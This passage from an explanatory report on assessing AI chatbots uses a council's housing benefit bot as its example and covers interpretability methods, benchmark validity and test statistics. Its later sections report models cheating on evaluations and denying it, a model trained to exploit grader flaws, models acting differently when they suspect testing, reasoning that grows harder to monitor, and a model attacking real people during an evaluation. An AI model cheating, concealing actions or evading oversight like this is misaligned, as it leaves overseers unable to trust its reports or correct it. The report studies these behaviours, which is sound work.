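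Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

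The reply explains many of the jumps, but it is of limited use to an assessor. A resident needs the whole answer to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A forecaster would also have to know in advance which finer measure to track in the small models.

Forecasts of task performance have a mixed record. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a selection of short programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power, but said that other abilities remained hard to predict. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI forecast the performance of models with 7 and 13 billion weights, using small models that took about 1% of the computing. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed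 existing data and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely.

This work mostly concerns base models and fixed test questions. Much of what a product can do now comes from post-training, tools and long written reasoning, and the formula has no term for any of them.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

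To explain a model's answer, a researcher could start by finding which texts make each neuron fire. Early attempts went badly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

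The leading explanation is superposition. A model needs to represent far more features (topics, names, grammatical roles and so on) than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons. Three features can share two neurons like this:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the results. For a text about housing, the activations are 1 and 0. The sum is 1 for housing and −0.5 for each of the other two features. If the layer treats negative sums as zero, only housing remains. For a text about both housing and football, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the sum for each of those features is 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works as long as features rarely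 occur together, which is usually true because most topics are absent from most texts. But neuron 1 responds to all three features, so someone who studied only that neuron would find no single meaning.

With thousands of neurons, a layer has room for many more patterns that barely interfere with one another.

### Extracting features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this packing. The basic version works as follows:

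1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations, h, from one layer.
2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list, f = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry in f stands for one possible feature.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild h from f. Its attempt is ĥ = Vf + c, where V and c are also learned.
4. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣf. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.
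5. People, or another language model, read the passages in which each feature is strongest and give it a label.

In 2024, Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set it to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge constantly, which is good evidence that the feature affects the output. The reconstructions used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

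### Tracing one answer

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, builds a graph of the links between features for a single prompt. They first trained a substitute, made of interpretable features, for the model's feed-forward parts. Software then runs the prompt with the attention pattern held fixed, records which features fire, and adds a correction wherever the substitute differs from the real model. Under those conditions, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product, so the software can calculate the strength of every link. It removes the weak links, and researchers group similar features by hand.

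One of their examples asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", and the graph shows how:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The words "capital" and "state" activate features that push the model towards naming a capital.
3. The features for Texas and for naming a capital together activate features that make "Austin" more likely.
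4. A weaker link runs straight from Dallas to Austin and skips Texas.

The researchers tested this account by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". With Georgia features, it answered "Atlanta". The Texas step therefore affects the answer, and the model does more than recall a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

This is a convincing explanation of one short sentence. The researchers wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Because the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why information moved from one word to another. The corrections have no interpretation. The graph also omits features that mattered by staying inactive. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph,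 and a reworded prompt needs a new one.

### Convincing features that do not help

The fact that many features look meaningful is weak evidence that they explain the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research with brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a developer bases a safety claim on such an explanation, an assessment team can ask whether the same method gave a similar result on an untrained network.

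Features have also done poorly on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations. A small classifier trained directly on the activations, called a probe, was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes that used features from a sparse autoencoder did worse on these new kinds.

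*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help automated auditors find this motive. They yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits. Sparse autoencoders had helped in an earlier study when researchers trained them on the documents that gave the model its motive, but an outside team would rarely have those documents.

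### A change of aims

These disappointments have changed what the largest research teams work on. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team kept the larger aim for longer. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically focused on breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within 18 months.

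Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to disappointment. Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

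Translating activations into text, by contrast, is proving feasible, according to Lindsey. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their tool a natural language autoencoder. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers take an activation, a list of numbers for one token, from a middle or late layer of the original model.
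2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this list in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the list.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

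A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be processing at a given point in a text. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

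The researchers also checked the descriptions in several other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the question plausibly hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which the question had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

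The researchers also used circuit tracing to check a case in which a user asked the model to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The circuit-tracing graph supported this, since features for "ends in 91" were active from the original question onwards and were stronger than those for the tool's result.

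The researchers can also edit a description, turn the original and edited versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished rhyme, the model switched its rhyme about half the time. So the description had captured, though only roughly, something that influenced the output.

Natural language autoencoders get many details wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, quotes figures for the Claude Opus 4.6 version: 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular names and 24% of those about finer details. An assessor can check these claims against the text, but has no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, which is what the assessor wants to know. Anthropic's *Natural Language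 Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading for themes and confirming findings with independent methods.

The outside researchers also trained a version for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using false summaries that they had Claude write for the first stage. This version scored 0.68 on reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal version's claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main stage of training. One likely reason for the similar scores is that both versions usually quoted the last token correctly, and the reconstruction depends mostly on that part of the description. The experiment used one older model and little training data, so the percentages are weak evidence about Anthropic's larger tools. But it does show that a good reconstruction score is not evidence that a description is true.

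The method is also limited by the computation it requires. The tool generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a simpler method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's later output, averages this effect over many positions in a large body of text, and uses the average to list the concepts the model is close to putting into words. Some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters and mostly discard those that give poor readings, which makes the intermediate steps of the model's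 reasoning show up more reliably.

### The case that full explanation is possible

Some researchers think the field gave up on interpreting individual neurons too early. Cammarata argues that superposition was a misreading of the evidence, including some he had helped publish. In the image model at the centre of the early work, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. When he retrained the model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99 to 100% of them became easy to interpret.

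One explanation for neurons that seem to do several unrelated jobs is that each job grew out of the one before. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these jobs were unrelated.

Cammarata separately counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, while 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations, and he calls his argument a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers could study a model's own parts without first training an autoencoder that loses some of the information.

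Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons in models with public weights detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. It is unclear whether these findings apply to the leading commercial models because, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, their designs are not public.

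Even on Cammarata's figures, 2 to 4% of Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons remain unexplained, which is tens of thousands of neurons. Labeling every neuron would still not show how they combine. Researchers had features for Dallas and Texas, for example, but needed a graph and an experiment to work out how the model reached "Austin". For an assessment team, a full explanation would have to let researchers predict a model's answers to requests that nobody has tried. Most of the published evidence so far addresses the narrower question of whether researchers can say what makes a neuron fire.

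## What testing a model's outputs can and cannot prove

The council's team cannot work out from the training data or the weights what the chatbot will tell residents, so it has to ask the chatbot questions and check the answers. A single wrong answer about the income limit proves that the chatbot can get the limit wrong, whatever the cause. It is much harder to show that the chatbot is accurate enough to launch, because that depends on thousands of conversations that have not happened yet.

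To support that claim, the team has to define accuracy, write a test for it, get the chatbot to answer as it would in use, mark the answers correctly, and show that the result holds for real residents. A mistake at any step can lead the team to base a false claim on a genuine score.

### Choosing the concept

Social scientists have long had to measure concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that people who evaluate AI should borrow a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The example of demeaning text below comes from Wallach and colleagues, and the last column applies the levels to the council's chatbot.

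| Level | Demeaning text | Accurate benefit advice |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by "demeaning" | Everything people might mean by "accurate" |
| Systematised concept | A list of patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease | The answer gives the rules and figures in force that day, and every deadline that applies to the resident |
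| Measurement instrument | A classifier trained to detect each pattern | 300 questions, and a benefits officer with a written marking guide |
| Measurements | Yes or no for each output | Pass or fail for each answer |

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests for stereotyping, relied on online workers who had only a broad definition of a stereotype. The workers had to use their own ideas of what counts as a stereotype, which may have contradicted each other, so it is hard to know what the scores measure.

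Writing the definition down also lets more people criticise it. The head of the housing benefit service may have no opinion on a classifier, but she can read the definition above and object that it leaves out what residents should do after their income changes.

Once the team has a definition, it can ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for this, and four are easy to apply here. The test should cover every part of the definition (content validity). Its results should agree with those of another trusted measure, such as a senior officer's review (convergent validity), and should not simply reflect something else, such as how politely the chatbot writes (discriminant validity). The results should also predict how often the chatbot is right after launch (predictive validity), which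 the council can check only by marking a sample of real answers later.

### Writing the test

Published benchmarks often lack this kind of evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They found that:

- 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
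- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the purpose.
- 12.3% took all their questions from whatever data was easiest to get.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

No agreed definition of "harmlessness" exists and a benchmark has to pick one, so using a contested definition is not necessarily a fault. The percentages are also rough, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review ends with papers from 2024 and leaves out companies' private tests. Still, a buyer can't assume that somebody has checked whether a well-known benchmark measures what its name suggests.

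The choice of questions can make a test score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators, so its writers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

The council could make a similar mistake. If staff write the test questions with the guidance open, they will use its words, and the chatbot's search will easily find the right passage. A resident might write "they stopped my rent money" and never mention housing benefit. Questions from the council's phone line or inbox, with personal details removed, would make a much better test.

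### Eliciting the behaviour

Elicitation means getting a model to show the full ability or tendency under test, and it can change a score greatly. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and a GPT-3 model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. A year later, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changes in formatting alone, such as spacing or separators, could move a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

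Those models are long out of date, and current ones usually reason step by step without a reminder, but they can still react strongly to small changes in wording. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that gave Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line at the top that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a team that ran only one version of the prompt would have reached a very different conclusion about Fable 5.2 from a team that ran only the other.

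A model's answers to questions about itself can also depend on how the questions are phrased. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* describes a project that asked models directly whether a scenario was real or a test. The answers varied so much with the phrasing that the project tried 162 versions of the question.

How hard testers should work to elicit an ability depends on the claim they are testing. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack has to try hard, because an attacker will. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too early. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

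Rewording a question until the chatbot gets it right would distort a test of the council's claim, because a resident asks once, in their own words, and acts on the reply. The team should therefore mark the first answer. It should still ask each question in several natural wordings, because if the answer changes with the wording, some residents will get the wrong one.

### Scoring the answers

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. This works for multiple-choice questions, but it will reject "28 days" if the answer key has "four weeks". Language models did at least some of the marking in 17.1% of benchmarks, and people were used in 13.0%. A language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but before relying on it, the council should have a benefits officer mark a sample of the same answers and count the errors that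 the model missed.

A model that can use tools may also reach a correct answer by cheating. In one of the software tasks METR (2026) used to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the final measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. METR also believes that the prompts in the test set-up can influence how often a model cheats.

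GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model that cheats. The UK AI Security Institute looked for cheating by five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found it in all five (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of the models would not admit it when asked. The institute also asked models whether they thought their actions were wrong. In the answers it published, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each sometimes called what they had done acceptable and sometimes unacceptable. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of how it got its score. Reading the transcript gives better evidence but takes far longer than reading the score.

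The council's chatbot has no tools to break into anything, but it could still get a false score. If a colleague saves the test questions and ideal answers in the folder the chatbot searches, it will find the answers and copy them.

### Which product the test covered

A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 was about whether the testers had used the same product that voters use. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a study of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. The researchers used common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into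 missing a deadline. On those questions, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one example in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to the NPR story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

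The developer interface lets other companies' software send requests to the model without the system prompt and other features of the consumer app. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a claim about what voters see should be tested on the product they use. The objection is much weaker, though, if the web results really were comparable. Gardner gives only one error rate for each chatbot. To settle the matter, the researchers would have to put the same questions to both interfaces on the same days and publish a separate error rate for each interface.

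The disputed part of the test may be the more relevant one for the council. The council's vendor also reaches the model through a developer interface, where the consumer app's safeguards may be missing unless the vendor adds its own.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the team puts 3,000 questions to the chatbot and finds no harmful answers. If the chatbot fails on a share p of requests, a randomly chosen test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

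**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. It gives the following bounds:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at one million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
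| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to 10 |

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one in every 1,000 requests. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. If the team finds one failure in the 3,000, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, or 1.6 in 1,000.

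Whether such a bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on how heavily the system is used and how much harm a failure does. If the bound is one failure in 1,000 answers, a council chatbot that answers 200 questions a day could fail about once every five days. That might be acceptable if the failure is an unclear answer, but not if it leaves a family unable to pay its rent.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent real requests, that the system stays the same, and that the marker catches every failure. All of these assumptions are doubtful for language models.

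A team that wants 3,000 tests might write 100 questions and have a language model reword each one 30 times. If the chatbot misunderstands a rule, it may fail all 30 versions together, and if it gets the rule right, the extra versions add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each question and r is the correlation between their results. With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. The rough upper bound on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.1% to 1.5%.

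Test results can bound a chatbot's real failure rate only if the test questions represent the ones people actually ask. If 1% of residents write in a language that the test leaves out, and the chatbot fails all of them, it can pass all 3,000 tests while its real failure rate is at least 1%. The election study shows that failure rates can differ by language. Gardner reports that 32% of answers to Spanish questions about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. People who try to make the chatbot misbehave are a harder problem, because they look for inputs on which it fails. Testing a random sample of ordinary questions does not bound how often they succeed.

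The bound applies only to the model, system prompt, search and guidance pages that the team tested. If any of these changes, the bound may still hold, but the old result no longer proves it. The team can run the same questions again, which takes little work if it has kept them and the marking guide.

The bound of 3/n holds only if the marker catches every failure. If the marker catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). A marker that misses half the failures raises the bound from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

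### When a model reacts to the test

The calculation would also fail if the chatbot behaved differently because someone was testing it. Even details irrelevant to a task can change a model's answers. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published an experiment with the research organisation Transluce. They gave models the same tasks but changed the user's name, email address and background. They used 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented colleagues of theirs, 70 celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks included estimating the chance of solving a hard problem, grading another answer and responding to requests that might be harmful.

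The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude's confidence that it could solve hard problems was 1.5 percentage points lower than for ordinary users, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were larger for a few people. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just predicted was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. In a comparison of 24 models from several companies, confidence was lower for her in 22, though the difference was statistically significant in only 16.

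Zhong and colleagues call this user awareness. It differs from evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, but it causes the same difficulty for testers. Testers often invent names and companies for their scenarios and assume these details don't matter. In the main experiment, the models mentioned a possible evaluation in their written reasoning in only 1.5% of runs and the user's identity in less than 1%, so the reasoning gave little warning.

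The council's team could check whether the chatbot treats groups alike by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in the resident's name. If the team runs each pair enough times to allow for chance, any consistent difference between the replies must come from the name.

### What the 96% figure counts

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December summary of the institute's pre-release tests of new models, reports a far higher figure. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

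The 96% figure counts runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in a test. It does not show how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it then acted differently. It also covers only one model and one test. To interpret the figure, an assessor would need the same count for ordinary use. If the model also considered the possibility in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use.

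Other figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being in a test about 21% of the time. But when it saw a test transcript next to a real one, it picked out the test 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can evidently notice signs of a test without writing about them.

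Anthropic reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an investigator using interpretability tools found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. This measure is much closer to what an assessor needs, but it requires access to the model's activations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about which way those choices changed or by how much.

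It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in a test than in real use. The extra line in peralice's experiment made Fable 5.2 behave better, as one would expect of behavior aimed at passing. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI. It compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, focusing on long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six models did worse in the tests.

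Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was supposed to measure changed the results substantially, and a correct statement moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use. A model may therefore do badly because it has misunderstood what the tester wants, so an assessor can't allow for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from every safety score.

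A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the situation, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismisses a bad result because the model "knew it was a test" would need to show that the model can tell tests from real situations.

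Evaluation awareness matters most for agents and for deliberate misbehaviour. It probably has little effect on whether a chatbot gives the correct income limit for this year. The council can still reduce the risk by sending its test questions through the same web page that residents use, without labels such as "Test user 3".

### The comparison with medicines

Regulators often approve medicines based on trial results without fully knowing how the medicines work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still debate how it works. If trials are enough for lithium, it seems unreasonable to demand an explanation of a chatbot's weights before a council may use the chatbot.

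The objection is right that good evidence about outcomes does not require a theory of the mechanism. Chatbot testers can also learn from drug trials, which usually compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included a human baseline. The council's phone staff make mistakes too, so a chatbot that gets 5% of answers wrong could be an improvement. The team won't know unless it marks a sample of phone advice using the same guide.

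But trial results carry over to patients because several conditions hold, and a language model meets them only in part.

A vendor can alter a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas a medicine's maker has to produce the same compound at the same dose and needs the regulator's agreement for major changes. The council can keep the product more stable by writing a specific model version into the contract and requiring notice of changes to the system prompt, but only until the developer retires that version.

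Regulators also approve a medicine for a defined population, such as adults with a particular condition. Doctors sometimes prescribe it to other people, for whom the trial evidence is weaker. People can ask a general chatbot anything, so no sample of questions can define the population it will face. Housing benefit is a much narrower subject, and the council has years of letters and calls to draw on. The analogy works fairly well for a housing benefit chatbot, provided it declines questions on other subjects.

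Patients can react to being in a drug trial, so researchers use placebos and, where possible, hide who is getting the real drug. A language model, unlike a drug such as lithium, may itself react to being tested, and there is no equivalent of a placebo to cancel this out. The nearest substitute is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

Finally, drug regulators keep watching after approval because trials miss rare harms. The rule of three applies to patients as well, so a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000 will probably not appear among 3,000 volunteers. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its approval in the United States, when a further trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A chatbot has the advantage that its logs can preserve every question and answer, though somebody still has to read them. Residents who get a wrong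 answer may never find out, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the answers were right.

The comparison also leaves out how much regulators know about a medicine before its main trials. They have laboratory and animal studies of its toxicity and data on how the body breaks it down. They also know roughly how the effect changes with the dose, so results at 10 and 20 milligrams help them predict the effect of 15. Assessment teams have no similar way to predict a language model's answer to one question from its answer to another, and even a reworded request may get a different answer. But unlike a drug company testing patients, a team can run thousands of tests in a day and put exactly the same questions to the old and new versions of a model after an update.

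The analogy therefore supports a claim about a particular chatbot, used for a particular purpose and checked after launch. Suppose the council keeps the version fixed, draws 300 questions at random from those residents really ask, and has an officer mark the answers. If the officer finds no serious errors, the council can reasonably conclude that the chatbot makes them on fewer than about one in 100 such questions. It would then have to mark a fresh sample from the logs every month to check that this is still true.

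## Where real assessments stop short

Marking 300 real questions would give the council evidence for a modest claim about its chatbot. Studies of assessments in practice have found that many teams lack what they need to produce such evidence. They struggle to get facts from developers and often don't know how to test for the harms that worry them. The studies draw on companies' accounts of their own work, a classroom exercise, developers' published documents and a New York law on hiring software. None of them followed a buyer through the assessment of a language model from start to finish.

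### What developers disclose

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) describes how companies carry out AI impact assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held a workshop with more than 20 companies in 2024 and consulted over 60 in total, across software, travel, finance and other sectors. A company typically decides whether a use of AI needs an assessment, gathers information about the model and the system, weighs the risks against the benefits, and then chooses safeguards and tests them.

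Many of the companies had trouble getting information from the developers and vendors who supplied their AI. Some suppliers refuse to answer for commercial reasons, while others don't know the answers because their training data is too large to check fully for faults or because they can't explain the model's behaviour. The buyer's questions may also go to a salesperson or lawyer who lacks the technical knowledge to answer them. A vendor that builds on another company's model, as the council's vendor would, may never have received this information.

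Companies may also look less closely at well-known suppliers and at those they already work with. A developer's name is no evidence that its chatbot answers questions about housing benefit correctly, though a famous developer may well be more careful than an obscure one.

Several companies told the Future of Privacy Forum that suppliers had become more open in recent years. One thought buyers could get answers by citing their legal duties and the damage that refusing to answer might do to the supplier's reputation. That may work for a bank, whose regulators expect it to question its suppliers, but a council may have no such duty to cite.

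Berrick gives no counts, so "many organizations" could mean 15 or 50. The companies spoke anonymously, which may have made them more candid, but the findings rest mainly on what they said about their assessments rather than on the assessments themselves.

A team whose supplier won't answer can turn to the documents that developers publish with a new model, often called model cards or system cards. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 of these release reports and 183 sources published after release on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the work of people who label data and moderate content. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough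 detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations 2.62.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so an outside paper that ignored bias would have been left out of the comparison on bias, while a developer's report that ignored it scored zero. The low score for developers is the more reliable finding, but it covers only what they published at release, and they may have run other tests they didn't publish.

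The published detail matters most to a buyer. On privacy, OpenAI's release reports scored an average of 0.47 and Anthropic's 0.11, so a privacy officer would find almost nothing in them to rely on. On bias, the averages were 1.47 and 1.22, between a vague mention and a bare result.

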